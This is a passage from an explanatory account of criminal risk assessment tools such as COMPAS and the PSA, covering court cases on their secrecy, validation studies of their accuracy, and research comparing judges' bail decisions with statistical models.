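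Loomis's presentence report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. It also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in prison, out of a maximum of 17 and a half.

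Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and called an expert, David Thompson. Thompson testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

On appeal, Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In July 2016 all seven justices rejected his claims about secrecy, individualised sentencing and gender.

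The claim about secrecy rested on a defendant's right to be sentenced on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had ruled for a man sentenced to death partly on information that his lawyers never saw. Loomis compared the secret formula to that withheld information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis and the judge had the same report. It listed 21 questions about his record and the answers to them, one of which was that he had 12 earlier arrests. Loomis could correct any wrong answer, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

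Loomis also argued that a score describes a group, as Northpointe's guide acknowledges, while a sentence has to fit the individual. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that a sentence determined by such a score could raise a due process problem, but they thought that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more complete information. Their view seems right but incomplete. A judge who expects trouble from a man with 12 arrests is also generalising from other people, but a defendant can ask the judge to explain that reasoning and can't question a COMPAS score in the same way.

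Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The state said the software only compared each person with a norm group of the same sex, while Loomis said it counted sex as a risk factor. The justices did not decide who was right. They held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex.

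Loomis did not argue that COMPAS violated the separate guarantee of equal protection, so the ruling leaves that question open. That argument might have been stronger, because in 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics to support the distinction.

### Why checking the inputs is not enough

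| What a defendant needs | What Loomis had |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 21 questions and answers about his record |
| Weights | None, because Northpointe treats them as a trade secret |
| Validation data | Studies from other states, but none of Wisconsin defendants |
| Expert | One, who could not examine the formula |

The justices addressed secrecy mainly in terms of the inputs. A New York parole case from the same month shows why that is a problem. Glenn Rodriguez, whose story the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler told in Washington Monthly, had spent 26 years in prison for his part in a crime that left an employee dead. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, had a job waiting for him, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board denied him parole, citing a COMPAS rating of high risk.

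Rodriguez believed that an official had given the wrong answer to a question about his conduct in prison. He could see the answer, which is all that the Wisconsin justices thought a defendant needed. But neither he nor the board knew how the software calculated the score, so he could not show how much the answer had affected it.

A score can also be wrong when all the answers are correct, because the developer may have given one of them too much weight. The same answers could produce a different decile if Northpointe used a different norm group. The argument about gender is further evidence, since both sides had Loomis's full report and still could not agree on how his sex affected his score.

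The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and had dissented when it refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

The justices also could not resolve the dispute over COMPAS's accuracy, saying they were in no position to judge the science. Loomis cited a 2007 report for California's prison system that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism there. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not, and a 2012 New York study was favourable. At a trial, the rules of evidence might have required a judge to decide whether the method was reliable enough to admit, but those rules do not apply at sentencing.

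The court's better argument was that the score had not affected the outcome. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. That may be a good reason to refuse a new hearing, but it does not show that Loomis had a fair chance to contest the score. A judge's later statement that a score made no difference is also hard to check.

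### The Wisconsin warnings

The justices ruled that a judge may not use COMPAS risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may inform a decision about whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but they cannot determine it. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS risk assessment must list these limits. It should also warn the judge that:

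- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The software uses a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
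- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices wanted officials to keep this list up to date. For example, a Wisconsin validation study would replace the warning that none exists.

The limits are hard to reconcile. Deciding that an offender cannot live safely in the community usually means deciding that he should go to prison. The justices also let judges use a low score to divert a prison-bound offender to some other sentence. If two such offenders differ only in their scores, and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the other goes to prison because of his score.

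Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to enforce this distinction, because it sees only the reasons a judge chooses to give. The warnings have a similar weakness, because they advise caution with a score of 8 out of 10 without specifying whether a judge should treat it as a 7, treat it as a 4 or ignore it. Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

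equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presented the decision as confirmation that the state could go on using COMPAS. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A refusal of that kind sets no precedent and does not endorse the state court's reasoning. *Loomis* therefore binds only Wisconsin's courts, which must follow it unless the state's Supreme Court overrules it or the US Supreme Court decides the question differently. Judges in other states may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

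### Canada requires the prison service to check

Two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada treated missing validation evidence very differently. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and potential for violence. He argued that no research had established that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

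The service had known about the concern for years. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, officials acknowledged it, closed Ewert's complaint in 2005 and told him they would review their assessment tools. The courts relied on that promised review when they dismissed an earlier case of his in 2007, but the service never completed the research.

Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The court held by seven votes to two that the service had breached this duty, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018). Law Times reported that the court considered a tool's results to be "information" under the statute. The duty therefore covers the score as well as the facts that go into it. The judges also considered another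 section of the law, which they read as acknowledging systemic discrimination against Indigenous people in the prison system.

Wisconsin had no validation study of its own population, and its justices required a warning in the file. In Canada, the agency broke the law by failing to do the research. The Canadian approach makes the research the responsibility of the agency, which has the records and money that a prisoner lacks.

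Ewert's victory was narrow. It depended on a statute about prisons, and his claims under Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms failed. The court formally declared that the service had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it did not find that they were inaccurate. In practice, the service had to check the tools or stop using them.

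### New York prisoners gain access to the formula

A group of New York prisoners got further than Loomis had in examining COMPAS. They were serving sentences of up to life for crimes committed before they turned 18, and in March 2018 they sued the state's parole commissioners. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Flores v. Stanford*, the prisoners said that the board kept refusing them parole without giving them a realistic chance to show that they had matured. In September 2019 a federal judge allowed their claims about due process and cruel and unusual punishment to proceed.

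COMPAS was only part of the case, but it raised a difficult conflict between accurate prediction and the law's treatment of youth. A tool built for accuracy will often give younger people higher scores, as the PSA does. The US Supreme Court has held that children are less culpable than adults and more capable of change. One of the plaintiffs, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had been convicted at 13. The board had refused him parole three times, and COMPAS rated him a high risk for violence. The prisoners suspected that the software was raising his score because of his youth. Northpointe had already handed over documents showing that age was an input, but not how much weight it had.

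In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce the norm group data and the regression models for its general and violent recidivism scales. Only eight named lawyers could see the material, and they could not discuss it with their clients. The prisoners' lawyers could not interpret it, so they asked to share it with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin had argued for years that open formulas could predict as well as COMPAS, had tried to uncover the COMPAS formula, and had said publicly that Northpointe should be put out of business. The company told the court that giving her access would threaten its "very existence".

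In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York weighed the prisoners' need for an expert against the danger to the company. The judge found Rudin's remarks troubling. But Rudin had never worked for a competitor, and she swore to obey the confidentiality orders. She could criticise secrecy publicly without using the confidential material. The models also consisted of specific numbers, which she was unlikely to reveal by accident. The judge let her see the models under extra restrictions.

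Northpointe had also pointed out that seven of the eight named plaintiffs had favourable COMPAS scores when the board refused them parole. This suggests that the secret formula did not keep most of them in prison. The judge still considered the formula relevant, because all eight were challenging the board's use of a tool they believed discriminated against young offenders.

By May 2023 the two sides were in mediation, and the court had not decided whether the board's use of COMPAS was constitutional. WSHU (2025) reported that New York had proposed a new parole rule in response to a class action for people convicted as minors. Radio Catskill dates that lawsuit to 2018, which fits *Flores*. The rule would make the board give "great weight" to characteristics of youth, such as immaturity, regardless of how COMPAS treats youth. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) supported the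 rule, but asked the state to make clear that nobody should lose a chance of parole for still being young at the hearing.

### Should trade secrets have special protection?

A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold evidence even when it is relevant. Wexler argues that courts should not recognise one for trade secrets in criminal cases, because judges can already refuse requests for irrelevant material and limit who sees what a company hands over. A privilege would only add the power to withhold evidence that a defendant needs. Defendants are also unlikely to compete with the company, since their aim is to stay out of prison.

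Developers argue that a formula is expensive to create and easy to copy. A company cannot make a leaked formula secret again, and without protection it may have less reason to invest in a better tool. The PSA is public, but the foundation behind it does not need to recover the cost through sales.

Protective orders, like those in *Flores*, are a compromise. The judge noted that courts routinely allow disclosure to lawyers alone in civil disputes over trade secrets, and that even in those disputes trade secrets have no absolute privilege. The New York prisoners benefited from this because they had brought a civil suit. Loomis was a criminal defendant, and the Wisconsin justices did not discuss a protective order. There seems little reason to give someone facing prison less access to the evidence than a company suing a rival.

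But this kind of access is slow and expensive. The *Flores* plaintiffs had private lawyers and still needed more than three years to get their expert access to the models. A defendant awaiting sentence may have only weeks. The expert's findings about the formula also stay confidential, so the next defendant has to start again. In an opinion piece described in Fordham Law's *Times Union* (2023), Fordham law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy of the COMPAS version that New York's parole board used, two years after the court had let Rudin see the models.

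## Whether outsiders could confirm that the tools predict, from 2018

In *Loomis* and *Ewert*, judges in two countries noticed that nobody had tested the tools on the people officials were using them to assess. Many validation studies existed for other populations. From 2018, researchers with no stake in the tools examined those studies more closely, and some ran their own tests using online volunteers, two-variable formulas and publicly available data.

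### What the reviews found

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. The AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) looked for studies of 11 sentencing tools and found 36. Its main result used only the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no tool developer among their authors. The AUCs in those studies ran from 0.57 to 0.75.

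A judge considers one defendant at a time, so an AUC, which describes pairs of people, has to be translated to be useful in court. Suppose that 20% of released defendants are arrested again, and that a court treats the highest-scoring fifth as high risk.

| AUC | Share of the high-risk group with a new arrest | Share of all people with new arrests whom the tool missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20% | 80% |
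| 0.57 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.64 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.73 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 45% | 55% |

These figures assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width among people with and without new arrests. Curves of other shapes would change the figures by a few points. Even at the top of the range, someone in the high-risk group will probably not have a new arrest, although the chance is about twice the average. At the bottom of the range, a judge learns very little from a high score.

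The two reviews describe similar numbers in very different words. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the sentencing results poor to moderate. This is partly because, under benchmarks common in this field, an AUC of 0.64 is good and 0.71 is excellent. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such labels because researchers apply them inconsistently. That seems wise, since a tool rated "excellent" can still rank 29 out of 100 pairs in the wrong order.

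AUCs have not improved much over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries, in which the average AUC was 0.66 for any offending and 0.72 for violent offending.

### Why the record is weaker than it looks

Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, and both concerned Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. At that rate, a group with a stated risk of 19% would have an actual risk of 10%.

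Another weakness is that the studies by independent researchers, 27 of the 36, covered only 30% of the people. The largest samples, nearly 290,000 people in two British studies of a tool called OASys, came from the tool's developers. The reviewers found no eligible validation study for two of the 11 tools, one of them Indiana's.

Developers' studies and small studies tended to report higher AUCs, and the highest figure for Static-99 came from a small study by a developer. A developer may get a higher figure without dishonesty, by training the staff who fill in the forms more carefully than a busy probation office would. Fazel and colleagues also have an interest, since Fazel helped develop OxRec, which they cite as an example of a better tool, with an AUC of 0.76.

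The reviewers also rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten of them, the researchers had records from only one state or region, so a person who moved away and was arrested elsewhere was counted as not rearrested. The reviewers concede that their checklist, designed for medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. Still, missing arrests would make stated risks look too high, which is another reason to be careful with the few existing calibration results.

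Finally, a tool can lose accuracy when it is used in a new place, because defendants, laws, supervision and the way clerks record missed court dates differ between jurisdictions. Yolo County, California, has published an account of this problem for a pretrial tool that researchers built in Ohio and more than 50 jurisdictions have since adopted. The usual remedy is to validate the tool on local cases.

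### What happens when a county checks

Pennington County, South Dakota, began using the PSA in 2018, partly to reduce the number of Native American people in its jail. They make up about 10% of the county's population and half of its prisoners. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested the scores on 4,570 cases in which the court had released someone on a promise to return.

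| Group | AUC, missed court date | AUC, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| White people | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Native American people | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The score for missed court dates worked as intended for white people. Of those with the lowest score, 84% came to every hearing, compared with 53% of those with the highest. The pattern was reversed for Native American people, of whom 43% with the lowest score and 60% with the highest came to every hearing. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using this score to set release conditions and to use it, if at all, only to offer voluntary help with getting to court.

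The advice is sound, but the county's records may exaggerate the reversal. Staff could record only the first problem in each case, either a missed court date or a new arrest. Someone arrested in the first week was therefore never counted as missing court, even if he would have skipped later hearings. If people with high scores were arrested sooner, they would appear to attend court reliably. The same rule shows that the summary is wrong to say about two-thirds of people had neither problem. Missed dates account for 37% of cases and new arrests for another 37%, so if no case can count as both, only about 26% had neither.

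The PSA performed unusually badly in Pennington County. Zottola and colleagues list 12 earlier validations, and by their benchmarks the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were each good or better in seven and fair in the other five. But differences between groups also appeared outside South Dakota. The relationship between the missed-court-date score and actual attendance differed by race in five of the eight places where researchers tested for this, and between men and women in all four places where they tested for that.

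In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested the PSA in New Mexico but could use just 10,872 of 53,268 potential cases, because only two judicial districts had reliable enough jail and court records. The PSA did fairly well in those cases, with court appearance falling from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest, although it was worse at predicting violence. The researchers could not check for racial differences because race was missing for 65% of the sample. Anyone repeating the analysis would also have to ask which districts it covered, because the summary names the First and the Thirteenth, while the body of the report gives the second one as the 12th in one place and the 11th in another.

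An earlier study of the state's largest county had better data. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, followed 22,387 cases. The correlation between the score for missed court dates and actually missing one was 0.25, which they describe as weak. The AUCs for the three PSA outcomes ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, which they describe as fair to good. They also found that the PSA's age factors had almost no correlation with new arrests in the county, though the PSA still gives a 21-year-old there two extra points for age.

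The best recent figure comes from New York City, whose tool predicts only whether people will return to court. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) tested it on arraignments from 2022 and 2023. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports that the tool had an AUC of 0.796 in that test. Among people with the top score of 25, 96% attended every court date, compared with under 50% of people who scored 11 or less.

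At least two things could explain why New York does better. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency chose the factors by analysing 1.6 million of the city's own cases, so they did not have to be carried over from another place. The city's judges also release most people charged with misdemeanours, which gives the researchers a wide mix of people to rank. In Pennington County, the researchers saw only people whom the court had trusted to return. The agency's *Updating the Data* (2026) describes how it updated the attendance rates behind its scores in March 2026. Lloyd Ohlin did essentially the same for the Illinois parole table.

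### Online volunteers against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted any better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The majority answer of the 20 people who read about each defendant was right 67% of the time.

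They also fitted a simple regression that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it too was right about 67% of the time. Equivant replied that the study confirmed that its product predicted well, and that the risk score had only six inputs. Both points may be true, but neither explains why a county should pay for a secret formula that predicts no better than a regression using two facts from a court file.

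In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained just five kinds of fact, all useful for prediction. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants had a new arrest, so people who tend to expect the worst lost little accuracy by doing so. A judge, by contrast, reads a messy file, may never learn what happened to the defendant, and often has to predict a rare outcome.

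The researchers varied these three conditions with 645 new participants and four sets of records. Two sets came from Broward County, one counting any new arrest and the other only arrests for violence. The other two came from states that used the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), and these records were detailed enough for the researchers to add ten facts to each description, such as a drinking problem or a lost job. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

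On the original Broward task, Lin and colleagues got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

The results for violent arrests were very different. Only 11% of these defendants had one, and the participants were told this repeatedly. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it, because they repeatedly predicted violent arrests that did not happen. COMPAS's accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because predicting no violent arrest for every defendant would also have been right 89% of the time.

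For that reason, ranking is the more informative comparison. In one of the LSI-R states, 9% of the people in the records went back to prison. When participants had all 15 facts and no feedback, the half of the group they considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for guessing. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and a regression fitted to the same facts reached 80%. With only the five basic facts, people had ranked defendants about as well as the statistical models, but the additional facts improved only the regression's ranking.

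The two studies are therefore consistent. Someone shown only a defendant's age, sex, charge and record has already been told which facts to consider, which is most of what a risk tool provides. It makes sense that they predict about as well as the tool. When the same person gets a fuller file and nobody corrects their mistakes, the fixed formula does better. Neither study tested judges, who have experience that online workers lack and see things that no description contains.

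When ProPublica's sample is corrected for the mistake that Barenstein found, predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right 64% of the time, and COMPAS is right only slightly more often.

### Trying to work out the COMPAS formula

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is much easier than finding its formula, because two formulas can be right equally often about different people. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to recover the formula. ProPublica's files included the raw scores behind the deciles. Rudin and her colleagues plotted these against age and noticed that at each age almost nobody scored below a certain level. The people at that level presumably had little or no criminal record, so how the level changes with age should show what age contributes on its own.

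The lowest scores at each age formed a curve that fell quickly among younger defendants and more slowly among older ones. This surprised the researchers, because Northpointe's guide describes the violence score as a sum in which age is multiplied by a fixed weight, which would give a straight line. They then subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to explain the remainder using criminal history. They succeeded only partly, since they did not have the defendants' answers to the full questionnaire. Adding race to the model did little to improve it.

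They concluded that ProPublica may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average, so if a regression models age too crudely, some of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race. This is a good objection to ProPublica's regression, but it doesn't affect the false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated from simple counts.

Rudin and her colleagues also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. They suspected typing errors in the inputs, but as outsiders they could not tell an error from a correct score that depended on information they had not seen.

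Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in the same journal that the paper had misdescribed the product and its purpose. The company could have settled the argument about age by publishing the curve. The court in *Flores* later gave Rudin access to the models, but its confidentiality orders stop her from saying whether the reconstruction was right.

### A formula short enough to read aloud

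Rudin's larger argument is that courts don't need secret or complicated models in the first place. With Elaine Angelino and other colleagues, she developed a method that searches for the most accurate short list of rules. For the Broward data it produced this one, which predicts whether someone will have a new arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
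3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, and a defendant can check it in a minute. If his file gives four prior offences and he has three, he can see that the mistake matters at age 30 but not at 19. Neither Eric Loomis nor Glenn Rodriguez could work out whether a mistake mattered to his own score.

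In this field, simple models appear to be as accurate as complex ones, or only slightly less, although supporters of complex models usually assume a larger gap. This is probably because the inputs are few and the outcome depends heavily on events that no court file records, including whether the police happen to make an arrest. Where a simple model predicts as well as a secret one, it is hard to see what a defendant or a judge gains from the secrecy.

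The list is easy to read, but it has weaknesses. It predicts an arrest for every man of 20, even one with no record, but not for a man of 21 with no record. It treats a woman of 20 differently from a man of the same age, which raises the constitutional problem that Loomis left undeveloped. A yes-or-no rule also hides the difference between a 51% risk and a 90% one. A points system like the PSA is less abrupt and almost as easy to check, and may be the better compromise. Angelino and her colleagues fitted the list before anyone had noticed the mistake in ProPublica's sample, so corrected data might give different rules.

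### A contest with public data

If the existing tools were poor because their makers lacked skill, a contest should have shown it. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, offered $723,000 in prizes for the best forecasts of which of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. Contestants could use any method and had dozens of facts about each person, including age, gang membership, education and earlier arrests.

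The judges used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. Lower scores are better. About 29% of the parolees had a new arrest in the first year, so a contestant who forecast 29% for everybody would have scored 0.29 × 0.71, or 0.206. The best first-year entries for men, produced with modern machine learning and a cash incentive, scored about 0.19, which is roughly a tenth lower.

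A separate prize for fairness scored entries by multiplying a measure of accuracy by one minus the gap between black and white parolees' false positive rates, counting any forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of arrest. George Mohler and Michael Porter pointed out that a contestant could do well simply by lowering every forecast of 50% or more to just below 50%. Nobody would then count as a predicted arrest, so both false positive rates, and the gap between them, would be zero. In their tests this trick did as well as more sophisticated methods or better. It would not change the parolees' actual risks or the ranking of those already below the cut-off. A court that bought a tool because of such a fairness score would learn almost nothing from the score about how the tool treats people.

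### Which results other people have repeated

The best-supported claim is only that these scores rank people better than chance. Researchers have found this for the PSA in at least a dozen places, using each place's own court records, although one of the PSA's developers co-wrote at least two of those studies. For the LSI-R, Fazel and colleagues found six large independent studies, with a pooled AUC of 0.64.

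COMPAS has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Fazel and colleagues found only one large independent study, of 25,009 people on parole in the United States. The New York State DCJS's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* reports an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation. The agency relies on the tool but did not build it. These studies test the tool's output without examining its formula, so a change to the software could make them out of date without any outsider knowing.

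Lin and colleagues reproduced Dressel and Farid's result with new participants and the same county's records, but it did not hold on their three other datasets. The finding that a few facts predict about as well as COMPAS also rests largely on those Broward records, including the mistake in them. The Georgia contest is useful partly because it doesn't rely on those records. Its data are public, its sample is larger, and anyone who thinks a more ingenious method would predict better can try to beat the winners.

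New York City's figure of 0.796 is harder for outsiders to check. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz published it through the agency that runs the tool, and that agency also conducted the interviews used for the scores.

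## Comparing predictions with the decisions of real judges, 2018 to 2026

Bail judges' predictions are harder to score than those of the online volunteers who competed with COMPAS, because the volunteers wrote down their forecasts. A judge records only a decision, which may reflect other things besides a forecast. Jailed defendants also have no outcome to compare, which is the selective labels problem. Since 2018 researchers have found partial ways around both problems. Their results suggest that most judges could reduce missed court dates and new arrests by following a formula more closely, but that a few judges do better than the formula.

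### How lenient judges supply missing outcomes

Judges may have jailed some defendants for reasons that the records leave out, so researchers cannot safely assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) relied instead on differences between judges. They used New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a pretrial release decision.

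Within a given courtroom and shift, cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records show what happens when a court releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed. The invented figures below show how a researcher can use this.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge's cases after a model jails 100 more people |
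|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Released and missed court | 150 | 120 | 90 |

The model ranks the 900 people the lenient judge released by predicted risk, and we count the 100 with the highest risk as jailed. In this example, 60 of those 100 missed court, which we know because the lenient judge released them. This brings the number jailed up to the strict judge's total, with 30 fewer missed court dates than under the strict judge, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

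Researchers can use the method to simulate jailing more people than the lenient judges did, but not to simulate releasing more, because it provides no outcomes for people whom even those judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume what would have happened if those defendants had been released. They repeated their simulations under several assumptions about how much the judges had noticed that was not in the records.

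### What the New York simulations found

The model used gradient boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors of the trees before it. The researchers then simulated a city that used the model for every release decision, ranking defendants by risk and releasing everyone below a cut-off.

They reported two main results, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Using the model to choose which defendants to jail would cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share as the judges did, or cut the share jailed by up to 41.9% without raising crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court. A city could have one of these gains or a smaller amount of each. In a later version of the same data, judges detained 28% of defendants, and a 41.9% cut would lower that to about 16%. Using the model could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains.

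Gains this large are possible because the judges were poor at separating high-risk defendants from the rest. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The additional people jailed by strict judges came from all parts of the risk range, not mainly from the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

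Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without using data on what defendants did afterwards. Following the model's predictions would have reduced crime compared with the judges' actual decisions. The model reproduces how judges usually weigh the facts but leaves out day-to-day variation, so much of that variation was probably noise.

These results concern a model that no court was using, and they assume that no judge would override it. They do not apply to the instruments that courts have bought or adopted. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, researchers found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own.

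### Judges may be pursuing other aims

If a judge releases a 19-year-old with a 50% risk of missing court and jails a 45-year-old with a 40% risk, Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison would count this as a mistake. But the judge may have estimated both risks correctly and decided that jail does more harm to a teenager. Judges in Virginia seem to have made a similar allowance for young defendants at sentencing.

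Bail decisions are better suited than sentencing decisions to studying prediction, because bail judges must by law consider what the defendant will do and leave punishment for later. Judges may still consider other factors. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether sympathy for defendants with jobs or spouses could explain their results, and the gains remained.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, addresses this objection with a test that needs weaker assumptions. An earlier draft, Rambachan (2022), lists three assumptions behind the 2018 comparison: judges care equally about every type of defendant, all judges have the same priorities, and their private information is equally good. Rambachan tests each judge separately and makes none of these assumptions.

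The test starts from a judge who forecasts accurately, using both the records and anything noticed in court. This judge releases a defendant if the risk of missing court is below some threshold t. The threshold can be different for, say, young and older defendants, to allow for leniency towards the young. The researcher then takes defendants who share a threshold and sorts them by predicted risk into ten bands. Everyone the judge released had a risk of at most t, and everyone the judge jailed had a risk of at least t. So for any two bands A and B,

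rate of missed court among people released in band A ≤ t ≤ rate among people jailed in band B

If the people a judge released from a high-risk band missed court more often than the people jailed from a low-risk band could have if they had been released, no single risk threshold can explain the judge's decisions. The judge's private information cannot explain the pattern either, because the comparison already allows for it.

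The rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court is unknown, but lenient judges' results set an upper limit on it. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of the defendants in one risk band, and 9% of all defendants in the band are released and miss court. Even if the 10% they jailed would all have missed court, the total would be 19%. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of the same band, and 5% of all defendants in the band are released and miss court. Then the defendants this judge jailed who would have missed court make up at most 14% of the band, or 35% of those jailed. If the people this judge released from a higher-risk band missed court 45% of the time, the judge has ranked some defendants in the wrong order.

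### How many judges fail the test

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases. One or two of the 25 could fail by chance, so the researchers also report a count that corrects for this.

| The judge's threshold may vary with | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
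|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6 |
| The defendant's race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

The published result that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the five judges in the third row. It addresses the objection about leniency to the young fairly directly, because those five fail even a test that allows them to treat defendants over 25 differently. The bottom row looks odd because allowing a judge more aims should make mistakes harder to prove. The likely reason is that the researchers regrouped the defendants for each version of the test, and some groupings reveal mistakes that others average out.

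The share of judges who fail is also a minimum. The test catches only decisions that no permitted threshold could explain, so a judge who passes may still forecast badly. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed. But Rambachan and Ludwig describe the New York judge's task as predicting missed court dates, so some judges may have failed this version for not predicting new arrests, which were not part of that task.

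Each failing judge's clearest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and most of these violations were in cases with black defendants. When the researchers tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. The failing judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. This fits the earlier finding about defendants with 48% and 75% risks but does not independently confirm it, because both studies use the same city's records and Ludwig worked on both.

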